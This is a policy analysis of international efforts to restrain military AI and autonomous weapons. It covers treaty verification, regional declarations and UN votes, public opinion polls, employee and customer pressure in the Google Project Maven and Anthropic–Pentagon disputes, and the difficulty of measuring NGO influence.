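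Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to move closer to the military world. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, but write in their own names. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, that its existing tools don't work on AI, and that AI researchers must take a leading role in building new ones with arms control experts. One of their examples of an existing tool is a detector from the 1980s treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart without opening them because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons.

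Inspectors have no equivalent of a neutron detector for software. They can't yet establish from a model's inner workings whether it would recommend a nuclear strike in a crisis, and a government could change the model after they left. Fujimoto and Benz want research on tamper-resistant ways to monitor military computing, how rivals can cooperate, and how to detect a gradual loss of human control. They admit that it may be too early for a full treaty and suggest starting with measures that make each side's conduct more predictable.

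Researchers also take the objections to arms control seriously. Inspections can expose weaknesses to an enemy, and some critics think arms control never changes the interests that cause wars. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. States have never agreed on how to verify it, for reasons that apply at least as much to AI: private companies do much of the work, many countries have the skills, and the same research serves peaceful ends. Researchers at Perry World House are less pessimistic. They think armies absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that AI's commercial origins help because companies' testing standards are already partly public.

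Scholars who work with armed forces give other reasons. One is that a specialist inside a project can tell a general that a system doesn't work, whereas an outsider may not learn that it exists. Another is that if the most scrupulous people refuse, the army will hire others. Arkin, whose research had military funding, hoped to build machines that would refuse unlawful orders. Many researchers in democracies also think their country is entitled to defend itself, a view that became easier to hold in Europe after 2022.

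This case has two weaknesses. Insiders rarely show what they prevented, and people who earn their living from a programme are not the best judges of whether it should continue. But the argument about verification is hard to rebut. Most people who know how to inspect a weapon without learning its secrets have worked in weapons laboratories, and a university that cut all ties with those laboratories would find it harder to train people to check whether a promise about AI is being kept.

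## What part do regional organisations play?

The members of regional organisations are governments, not the scientists and campaigners who may advise them. The European Union speaks at treaty meetings in its own name. In other regions, neighbouring states more often agree on a position at a regional meeting and then repeat it in Geneva or New York. This especially helps small countries, because a mission with three diplomats can't follow every paragraph of a draft for a week, but it can join a statement that someone else reads out.

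### The EU as a participant

Løvold notes that the EU has been an observer in the CCW since 1995. It can't block a decision, and it relies on the custom of letting observers speak, which Russia now disputes. It has a stronger position in the UN General Assembly, where since 2011 its representatives have been able to speak early in debates, present proposals and reply to criticism, though they can't vote.

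EU members have to agree on a foreign policy statement before anyone delivers it, which is difficult on autonomous weapons. Austria leads the yearly General Assembly resolution, and Belgium and Ireland were also among its main sponsors in 2025. Poland abstained that year, while Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph that drew the most votes against. Poland had backed a different approach in March 2023, when it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on how existing law applies to these weapons, according to the American delegate's speech in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). A statement that both Austria and Poland can accept will usually be more cautious than one Austria would write alone.

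The European Parliament can go further because it needs only a majority. In September 2018 its members voted 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to urge EU governments to work for a treaty banning weapons that attack without meaningful human control. Campaigners welcomed the vote, but it was not binding, because national governments control EU foreign policy.

The Parliament has more power over spending. It pressed for a limit in the 2021 law that set up the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research. The fund can't support lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people, though it can support defensive early warning systems and countermeasures. This seems to be the only legally binding regional measure on autonomous weapons. It covers only EU money, so a member state can still develop such weapons with its own money.

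### Three regional calls for a treaty

In February 2023 the government of Costa Rica and FUNPADEM, a local NGO, held the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons. Nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean attended, according to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article by two Human Rights Watch staff members. The participants agreed in the Belén Communiqué to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument". The president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, addressed the conference, and Human Rights Watch gave a presentation. Diplomats had already consulted in New York and Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean States*, so they had probably settled much of the text before they arrived.

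The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) followed in September with a conference in Port of Spain. Its crime and security agency hosted the meeting jointly with Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, the Stop Killer Robots campaign and one of the campaign's members, the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International. The Red Cross's director for the Americas urged delegates to "agree a strong regional declaration", according to the ICRC.

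Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes the declaration's commitment to work for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are "unpredictable or uncontrollable" or used against people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The Red Cross had recommended almost the same rules since 2021.

CARICOM notes that global discussions have focused mainly on war and humanitarian law, while its Caribbean members also worry about gangs getting hold of the weapons and about their use in policing and border security. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a new protocol under it might not cover police drones.

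In April 2024 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Freetown. Its *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) warns that autonomous weapons may become easy to copy and trade, including among terrorists and criminal networks. The representatives promised to support urgent negotiations on a treaty. They also agreed to "endorse the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", which suggests they didn't think they had one yet. According to Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*, Richard Moyes of Article 36 spoke on an expert panel.

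NGOs probably influenced the wording as well as who was invited. The Caribbean declaration from Port of Spain and the West African communiqué from Freetown both mention "digital dehumanisation", a term that Stop Killer Robots uses for machines reducing people to data. West African diplomats may have taken the term from the Caribbean declaration, which their communiqué cites, but it would still have originated with the campaign.

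None of the three texts binds anyone. Governments didn't ratify them, and a government that changes its mind breaks no law.

### Southeast Asia and the African Union

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was more cautious. In February 2025 its defence ministers issued a joint statement on AI in defence that promised cooperation, shared knowledge and responsible use. The statement is also non-binding, and it doesn't call for a treaty. Defence ministries agreed on it among themselves, without the NGO partners that had helped organise the meetings in Costa Rica and Trinidad.

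One ASEAN member, the Philippines, wanted more. It sent a delegation to a regional conference in Costa Rica, where its representative called Latin Americans "kindred siblings", according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*. The Philippines held its own regional meeting in Manila that December.

The African Union's human rights commission adopted a resolution in 2021 on the need for meaningful human control over weapons. In 2024, the union's Peace and Security Council asked for a common African position on military AI. Neither step binds member states. On autonomous weapons, the African Group, through which African diplomats coordinate at the UN, has been more active than the union's own bodies.

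### Did the declarations change how states voted?

The November 2025 roll call on Austria's resolution in the United Nations First Committee lets readers compare regions that had called for a treaty with those that hadn't.

| Group, with number of UN members | Joint call for a treaty | In favour | Abstained | Did not vote | Sponsors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (33) | Yes, 2023 | 26 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
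| CARICOM (14, also counted above) | Yes, 2023 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| ECOWAS (12) | Yes, 2024 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ASEAN (11) | No | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union (27) | Parliament only, 2018 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

All 11 ASEAN members voted yes although they had never jointly called for a treaty, so a regional declaration was not necessary to win a government's vote. The table also does not show that the declarations changed any government's position, because the conferences in Costa Rica and Trinidad took place before the first General Assembly vote and there are no earlier votes to compare.

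Earlier statements by governments suggest that many already wanted a treaty before the conferences. The African Group called for a binding instrument in 2021, as the Freetown communiqué recalls. Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone were among a group that proposed a draft protocol to the CCW in 2022. Governments that already wanted a treaty were also the most likely to host a regional conference.

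Mali and Niger both voted against the resolution in the First Committee in November 2023, according to the United Nations. When the full Assembly voted that December, Mali again voted no but Niger abstained, Human Rights Watch (2024) reports. In November 2025 both voted in favour. An ECOWAS communiqué seems unlikely to explain the change, because both countries had announced in January 2024, before the Freetown meeting, that they were leaving the organisation, and they left a year later. They also cast no votes in the 11 separate ballots on the 2025 resolution's paragraphs, which suggests their support was less than enthusiastic.

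Argentina moved the other way. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, lists it among the countries represented in Costa Rica. Javier Milei became president that December and brought Argentina's foreign policy closer to Washington's. In 2025 Argentina abstained on the resolution and was one of five countries to vote against its most disputed paragraph. It also voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to the United Nations. The communiqué evidently did little to hold the new government to its predecessor's position.

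More plausibly, the regional meetings brought in more countries and helped move the discussion to another forum. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* argues that the Costa Rica meeting made it normal to work on the subject outside the CCW and included Caribbean states that weren't represented at the CCW. The Port of Spain declaration encouraged work in the General Assembly two months before the Assembly's first vote on these weapons. By 2025 Latin American and Caribbean states made up 12 of the resolution's 31 sponsors.

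The 2023 resolution also acknowledged the regional conferences. Iran's delegate objected in the First Committee that such acknowledgements didn't belong in a global document. The regional meetings added support to an effort that was already under way, since Austria had organised a joint statement by 70 states in the General Assembly in 2022.

The African Group made the clearest difference to the number of supporters. In March 2026, Automated Decision Research recorded 41 countries in favour of negotiating from the CCW expert group's text, 26 of them for the first time. A joint African statement accounted for part of that increase. At the next session, the African Group called the text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". Many of its members would probably never have made a statement on their own, so without the group the campaign's total of 76 supporters would have been noticeably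 smaller.

### When a regional agreement became law

A regional declaration can lead to a binding treaty on weapons, as it did in Latin America in the 1960s. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico announced that they wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat, led the negotiations, and governments began signing the Treaty of Tlatelolco in Mexico City in February 1967. Diplomats did nearly all the work, and campaigners helped much less than they later did with the landmine treaty.

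Members of the treaty may not test, use, make, acquire or store nuclear weapons, or let anyone else station them on their territory. The treaty was to take effect only once every country in the region had joined and outside powers had given certain guarantees. The negotiators expected some governments to hesitate, so they allowed each government to waive those conditions for itself. Most did, and by 1969 the treaty was in force among 11 countries.

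The members then set up an agency in Mexico City, known by its Spanish initials, OPANAL, to oversee the treaty. They regularly report to OPANAL that they have done nothing prohibited. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. OPANAL also organises members' meetings and coordinates their views on disarmament.

In a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT commit not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members, in return for the members' restraint. All five had ratified the protocol by 1979, though some attached conditions that OPANAL still asks them to withdraw.

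The Treaty of Tlatelolco did not stop nuclear programmes by itself. Argentina and Brazil, the two members most able to build a bomb, kept it from fully applying to them until 1994, and both secretly worked on enriching uranium meanwhile. They changed course after civilian governments replaced military rule and the two countries began inspecting each other's plants, and they could then fully join a treaty that already existed. When Cuba joined in 2002, all 33 countries in the region were parties.

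Other regions copied the idea, with treaties covering the South Pacific (1985), Southeast Asia (1995), Africa (1996) and Central Asia (2006). The nuclear powers have given these regions less complete guarantees than Latin America, and the United States has ratified only the Latin American guarantees. In the Middle East, where Israel has nuclear weapons that it doesn't acknowledge, decades of resolutions have not produced a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 2025 the First Committee adopted Mexico's resolution on the Treaty of Tlatelolco without a vote, so the Latin American arrangement, at least, is no longer controversial.

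ECOWAS members declared a non-binding moratorium on importing and making small arms in 1998. After lobbying by West African NGOs, they replaced it with a binding convention in 2006.

A zone free of autonomous weapons would share one advantage with Tlatelolco, since most members would be giving up something they don't yet have. Compliance would be much harder to check, because a drone's software can change overnight. A regional ban would also do little about weapons smuggled in from outside, which was the main worry at the Port of Spain and Freetown meetings and may be why governments at both asked for a global treaty.

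### Why regional agreement has limited force

Just Security names ten countries that invest heavily in autonomous weapons, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Turkey. None of the ten belongs to the groups that adopted the three declarations. The United States and Russia sent observers to Costa Rica, but both were still resisting binding rules in November 2026. Regional organisations whose members are more involved with the technology have other commitments. Most EU countries, for example, are in NATO, and those closest to Russia are reluctant to limit weapons they might need.

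Small delegations are a more ordinary limit. Grenada's UN ambassador helped present the Caribbean declaration in Port of Spain, yet Grenada didn't vote on the 2025 resolution. Automated Decision Research names no African or CARICOM country among the most active speakers at the expert group's March 2026 session. A joint statement lets these governments state an opinion, but the delegate who reads it out can't accept or refuse an amendment without consulting the others. When the review conference's mandate was changed on the last night, as Løvold describes, a group of dozens of governments had very little time to agree on a reply.

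## Does pressure from the public, employees and customers restrain military AI?

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often say that most people agree with them. Polls on machines that kill without human control support this claim, but people accept other military uses of AI much more readily. To restrain military AI, even a clear majority has to influence somebody who decides what an army buys. In recent years, the employees and customers of technology companies have come closer to having that influence than voters have.

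### What people in nine countries accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which Ipsos conducted online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with 4 as the midpoint.

The first three uses did not involve killing anyone directly: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three did: identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and, in a defence system, detecting and destroying enemy units "without human intervention". The table gives the average rating for each use.

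| Country | Find supply routes | Recommend evacuation routes | Disrupt communications | Identify air-strike targets | Suggest attacks | Destroy units without a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
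| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The autonomous system got the lowest rating in every country, but only British respondents rated it below the midpoint. People objected much less to software that identifies targets for air strikes, which averaged about 5.05 across the nine countries, not far below the 5.27 for finding supply routes. Campaigners have paid this kind of software less attention than autonomous weapons, and the public doesn't seem to be more concerned about it than they are.

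These averages probably overstate support somewhat, because they leave out people who gave no rating, who tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle. In France 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. The sample also excludes Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the attitude most strongly associated with support was a belief that AI benefits society. On the seven-point scale, each extra point of that belief went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses combined. Hawkish views on military force came next, at 0.17. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted the combined score. It did predict lower support for the autonomous system, but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor. Differences between countries explained only about 5% of the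 variation.

People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers suggest that respondents who think AI is powerful may want their own country to have it. Another possibility is that some people give high scores to most statements, which would also help explain why respondents with more faith in international rules were more supportive.

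The researchers infer that everyday experience of AI may shape opinion more than fear of killer robots does. Older American evidence gives some reason to doubt this. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used surveys from 2018 and 2020 and found that people familiar with AI were more supportive of its use in cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not of its use in weapons.

### How a question produces a majority

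The people who gave the autonomous system these middling scores also agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The American average was 6.05 out of 7, and the lowest, in China, was 5.49. The two questions bring different things to mind, so the answers are less contradictory than they look. The statement is about a moral principle, while the scenario describes a "defence" system that hits enemy units on a battlefield, apparently works, and harms no civilians.

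The campaign's own polls resemble the first kind of question. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of autonomous weapons, then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62% of people in 28 countries were opposed and 21% in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line, and 42% worried about technical failures.

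Opposition to lethal autonomous weapons rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in late 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). It barely changed after that. Views differed widely between countries. In the 2018 poll, half of Indian respondents and 41% of Israelis supported the weapons.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, tested how far public support for autonomous weapons depends on context. In his American experiment, published in 2016, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons and 38% supported them when given no further details. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of survey research, gives figures that appear to come from the same experiment, with support at 61% when respondents were told that the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41% when they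 were told that the weapons were offensive and no more effective. Horowitz has also found that people are more likely to support the weapons when a question stresses costs and benefits instead of morality, even if they are told that the weapons would be less effective than human forces, according to a student newspaper's report of a talk (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News).

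Public opinion mattered legally as well as politically. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch had cited the Martens clause, an 1899 provision that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated that conscience.

Charli Carpenter objected to Horowitz's experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that he had tested only considerations that favour the weapons, when he could also have told people about robots that malfunction or kill civilians. Her own 2013 survey had asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about the weapons without giving them any reasons for or against, and 55% were opposed. When she asked respondents to explain their answers, most supporters talked about protecting their own forces, while opponents tended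 to give moral reasons. She argued that conscience is what holds people back when a weapon would be useful, so an experiment that stresses usefulness does not measure it.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that most people know little about autonomous weapons and form opinions by listening to politicians and campaigners. A survey without context records a first reaction, which may not last. He had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already found that people were initially opposed.

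Carpenter has the better argument about what the campaign's polls can prove in law, and Horowitz has the better one about what would happen if a president wanted the weapons. A government arguing for the weapons would say that they save soldiers' lives and that the enemy has them too.

Later studies suggest that opponents don't all object for the same reason. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorted Americans by whether their view was a moral conviction and whether it concerned the weapon itself or its results. Moral conviction was common, but some people's attitudes depended on results, especially on whether the weapons would protect civilians. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an American experiment from 2023, worry about accidents was more closely linked to people's attitudes than worry about responsibility or human dignity. Opposition based on worry about accidents could fade if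 the weapons became more reliable.

Public opinion can also move the other way. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. A widely reported accident might therefore help the campaign more than another poll would.

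### How could opinion reach a decision?

Turkey had the strongest opposition of any country in the 2018 Ipsos poll, at 78%, and the second strongest in 2020. It has nonetheless become a leading exporter of armed drones, and its government, like the US government, has preferred existing law to a new treaty.

Elections put little pressure on military AI because few people base their vote on it, and many have no opinion about it. The Nuclear Freeze campaign worried the White House because it had mass marches and ballot victories behind it. There have been no similar marches or ballot victories over military AI.

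Parliaments can act without a mass movement, though governments may ignore them. In 2018 Belgium's parliament asked its government to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The next year the campaign commissioned a YouGov poll on a ban in ten European countries, including Belgium and Ireland. None of the ten governments was then working for new law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019). In October 2026 Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations. Public opinion may have helped, but so did extensive diplomacy.

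Engineers have some power because armies and companies compete to hire people with rare skills. But most of them don't refuse military work on principle. In a 2019–2020 survey of 160 American AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects.

Pressure on companies is the most promising way to restrain military AI. The leading AI companies sell the same models to the public as to the military, so they have ordinary customers to offend, unlike landmine makers, which sold to armies. They also employ people who could easily find other jobs, and supply tools that the Pentagon can't quickly build for itself.

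### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017. Its analysts had more drone video than they could watch and wanted software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google joined that September without announcing it. When the news site Gizmodo reported the contract in March 2018, Google said the software only flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses".

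By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company should not be in the business of war. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. Members of ICRAC, a committee of academics that had started the campaign against autonomous weapons, organised a letter of support from researchers elsewhere.

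On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google would not build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that broke international norms, but it would still work with armed forces on cyber security, training and similar tasks. In October it also stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

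The protest had cost Google significant business, since internal emails suggested that Maven's budget could grow from about $15 million to $250 million a year. But Maven continued with other suppliers, and Palantir, a data company that has always sought military customers, became the main one. In 2024 an American official confirmed that Maven's software had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. By 2025 Palantir's contract for the system was worth up to about $1.3 billion.

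Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but names no forbidden uses.

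Employees had less power by then. After large layoffs in 2023, engineers had less reason to expect they could find another job. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google's rivals were also selling to the Pentagon, and the war in Ukraine had made defence work more respectable.

Employees tried again in April 2026, when several hundred asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google still signed an agreement that, according to press reports, allowed any lawful government use of its models. The company had already dropped its pledge after less than seven years, and it didn't need any outsider's agreement to do so.

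### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted military work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the armed forces already used Claude on classified networks.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of that week to accept. Amodei refused two days later.

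Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. In Horowitz and Maxey's terms, his objection to the weapons depended on results. He objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and because the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data the government can legally buy.

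The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the law should determine how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto in the middle of an operation. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* says the Pentagon wanted the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Pentagon officials denied wanting mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides disagreed more about who could forbid such uses than about what the armed forces would do.

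On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and that military contractors could not do business with it. The government typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to adversary governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

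Many employees and customers took Anthropic's side. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their employers to hold to the same two limits, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the company's deal. Claude rose to first among free apps in Apple's US App Store, and some users cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, Microsoft and several civil liberties groups supported Anthropic in court.

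NGOs played a smaller part. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials, including two linked to the advocacy group, asked Congress to investigate the label. The advocacy group also commissioned a poll in which about three-quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Wording also affected the results of another poll that February. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans thought companies should be able to limit how their AI is used even if the government disagrees. When the alternative was giving the military full access for national security, support fell to 58% among Democrats and 43% among Republicans. Overall, 53% would let companies set limits and 29% would require full access.

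### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in March. It had to file two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review decisions under one of them.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures later that month and issued a final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the label was "unlawful retaliation". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* says the retaliation was for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration during the negotiations. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her ruling the armed forces can drop Claude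 for another supplier, but can't tell contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the label in the second case. It found "ample support" for the decision, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, presents the ruling as confirming Hegseth's main point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

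CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, both large investors in Anthropic. Its concern is still reasonable, because a company that writes limits into a military contract must now consider that the government may treat those limits as a danger.

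The two rulings concern different legal powers, so both can stand. As far as public reports show, Anthropic was still protected from the wider boycott but shut out of military contracts in early December 2026, and it had kept both of its limits.

### Did the work stop, move or change?

Neither case ended a military programme. Maven grew after Google left it. Most of what armies do with AI, including software that helps people choose targets, fell outside the two uses that Anthropic had refused. *The Washington Post* reported on 4 March 2026, days after Trump's order, that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran.

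When a company withdraws from military work, the work usually moves to another supplier. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after staff protests and press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians, but the unit had reportedly already planned to move its data to Amazon. Switching takes time, and the second choice may be worse, so Google's departure could have slowed Maven. Nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude, which suggests that it could not do so immediately.

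Pressure changed some contract terms. Within days of signing, and after complaints from users and staff, OpenAI amended its agreement to say that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal. The clause on weapons is weaker because it forbids the models to direct autonomous weapons on their own only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach, because much of the work is classified.

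The dispute may have made other terms worse from the campaigners' point of view. Before 2026 the Pentagon worked with a supplier that forbade two uses outright. Afterwards it insisted that suppliers allow any lawful use and signed up more of them, which made it easier to do without any one supplier.

The employees at Google and OpenAI who signed the joint letter understood this problem. If every leading company had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, wait or use weaker models. Instead, Google and OpenAI signed separate agreements with the Pentagon. Companies can't easily maintain a joint refusal, partly because competition law restricts agreements among rivals, and any company can win a contract by accepting what the others refuse. Congress could impose the same limits on every supplier and on the Pentagon itself, but it had not done so, which is why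 the companies were arguing over contract clauses.

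## Does including outsiders change what states do with AI in defence?

Outsiders have helped to change contract clauses, resolutions and speeches about military AI. It is much harder to tell whether any army has bought or used a weapon differently because of them. Influence could show at five levels:

- The agenda: governments discuss a subject that they would otherwise have ignored.
- The wording of texts: a resolution, draft treaty or declaration contains an outsider's idea or phrase.
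- Declared positions: a government says it supports a rule that it used to oppose.
- National law and policy: a parliament or ministry changes a rule that officials have to follow.
- Procurement and conduct in war: an army declines to buy a weapon, has it designed differently or holds its fire.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink used a similar list in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international campaigns. Governments generally have to give up more to make the changes lower on the list. Discussing autonomous weapons takes a few weeks of a diplomat's year, while doing without them might mean more soldiers die. But governments don't have to go through the levels in order. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but made no new antipersonnel mines for decades.

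### Why cause is hard to establish

Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, define influence as causing outcomes that would not otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe a world in which Human Rights Watch ignored autonomous weapons, so researchers compare talks where outsiders had a lot of access with talks where they had little. Those talks usually differ in other ways too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of access.

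Governments that already share an NGO's aims are the most likely to let it into talks. If the talks then produce a strong text, those governments might have written it without the NGO. Böhmelt, Bernauer and Koubi (2015), in *The marginal impact of ENGOs in different types of democratic systems*, describe a similar problem within countries: democracies give environmental groups more room to work and also tend to adopt better environmental policies for reasons unrelated to those groups. Researchers who ignored this would credit the groups with the effects of democracy.

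NGOs also choose their causes, and Charli Carpenter found that the leading organisations prefer problems with a feasible remedy. The causes they turn down rarely become case studies, so the campaigns that researchers can study are partly the ones that experienced people expected to win.

Events that affect all states at once may also explain changes in policy. Between 25 January and 24 February 2023, the Pentagon reissued its policy on autonomous weapons, the Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit, the United States proposed a declaration on military AI, and Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a treaty. Campaigners had worked towards some of this for years. But Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so foreign ministries had new reasons to think about drones and AI.

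In November 2023, governments in the CCW sent observers out of the room while they settled the mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons, which comes fairly close to an experiment. The new mandate was somewhat stronger than the old one, although it should have been weaker if being in the room were what mattered. It asked for elements of an instrument, whereas the previous mandate had asked only for "possible measures". However, the UN General Assembly's First Committee had adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons about two weeks earlier, with strong support from campaigners. The campaigners may have influenced the closed meeting without attending it, and a simple comparison of open and closed meetings would miss that.

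### What NGOs say about their own influence

Between December 2011 and July 2012, Tallberg and colleagues surveyed NGOs that dealt with the UN, its environment programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. They approached 900 NGOs, and 423 completed the questionnaire. Respondents rated their NGO's impact on policy in the body it was most involved in, from 1 (no impact) to 10 (extremely high). They also said how many opportunities they had to take part, and how often they supplied expertise or information about the people affected.

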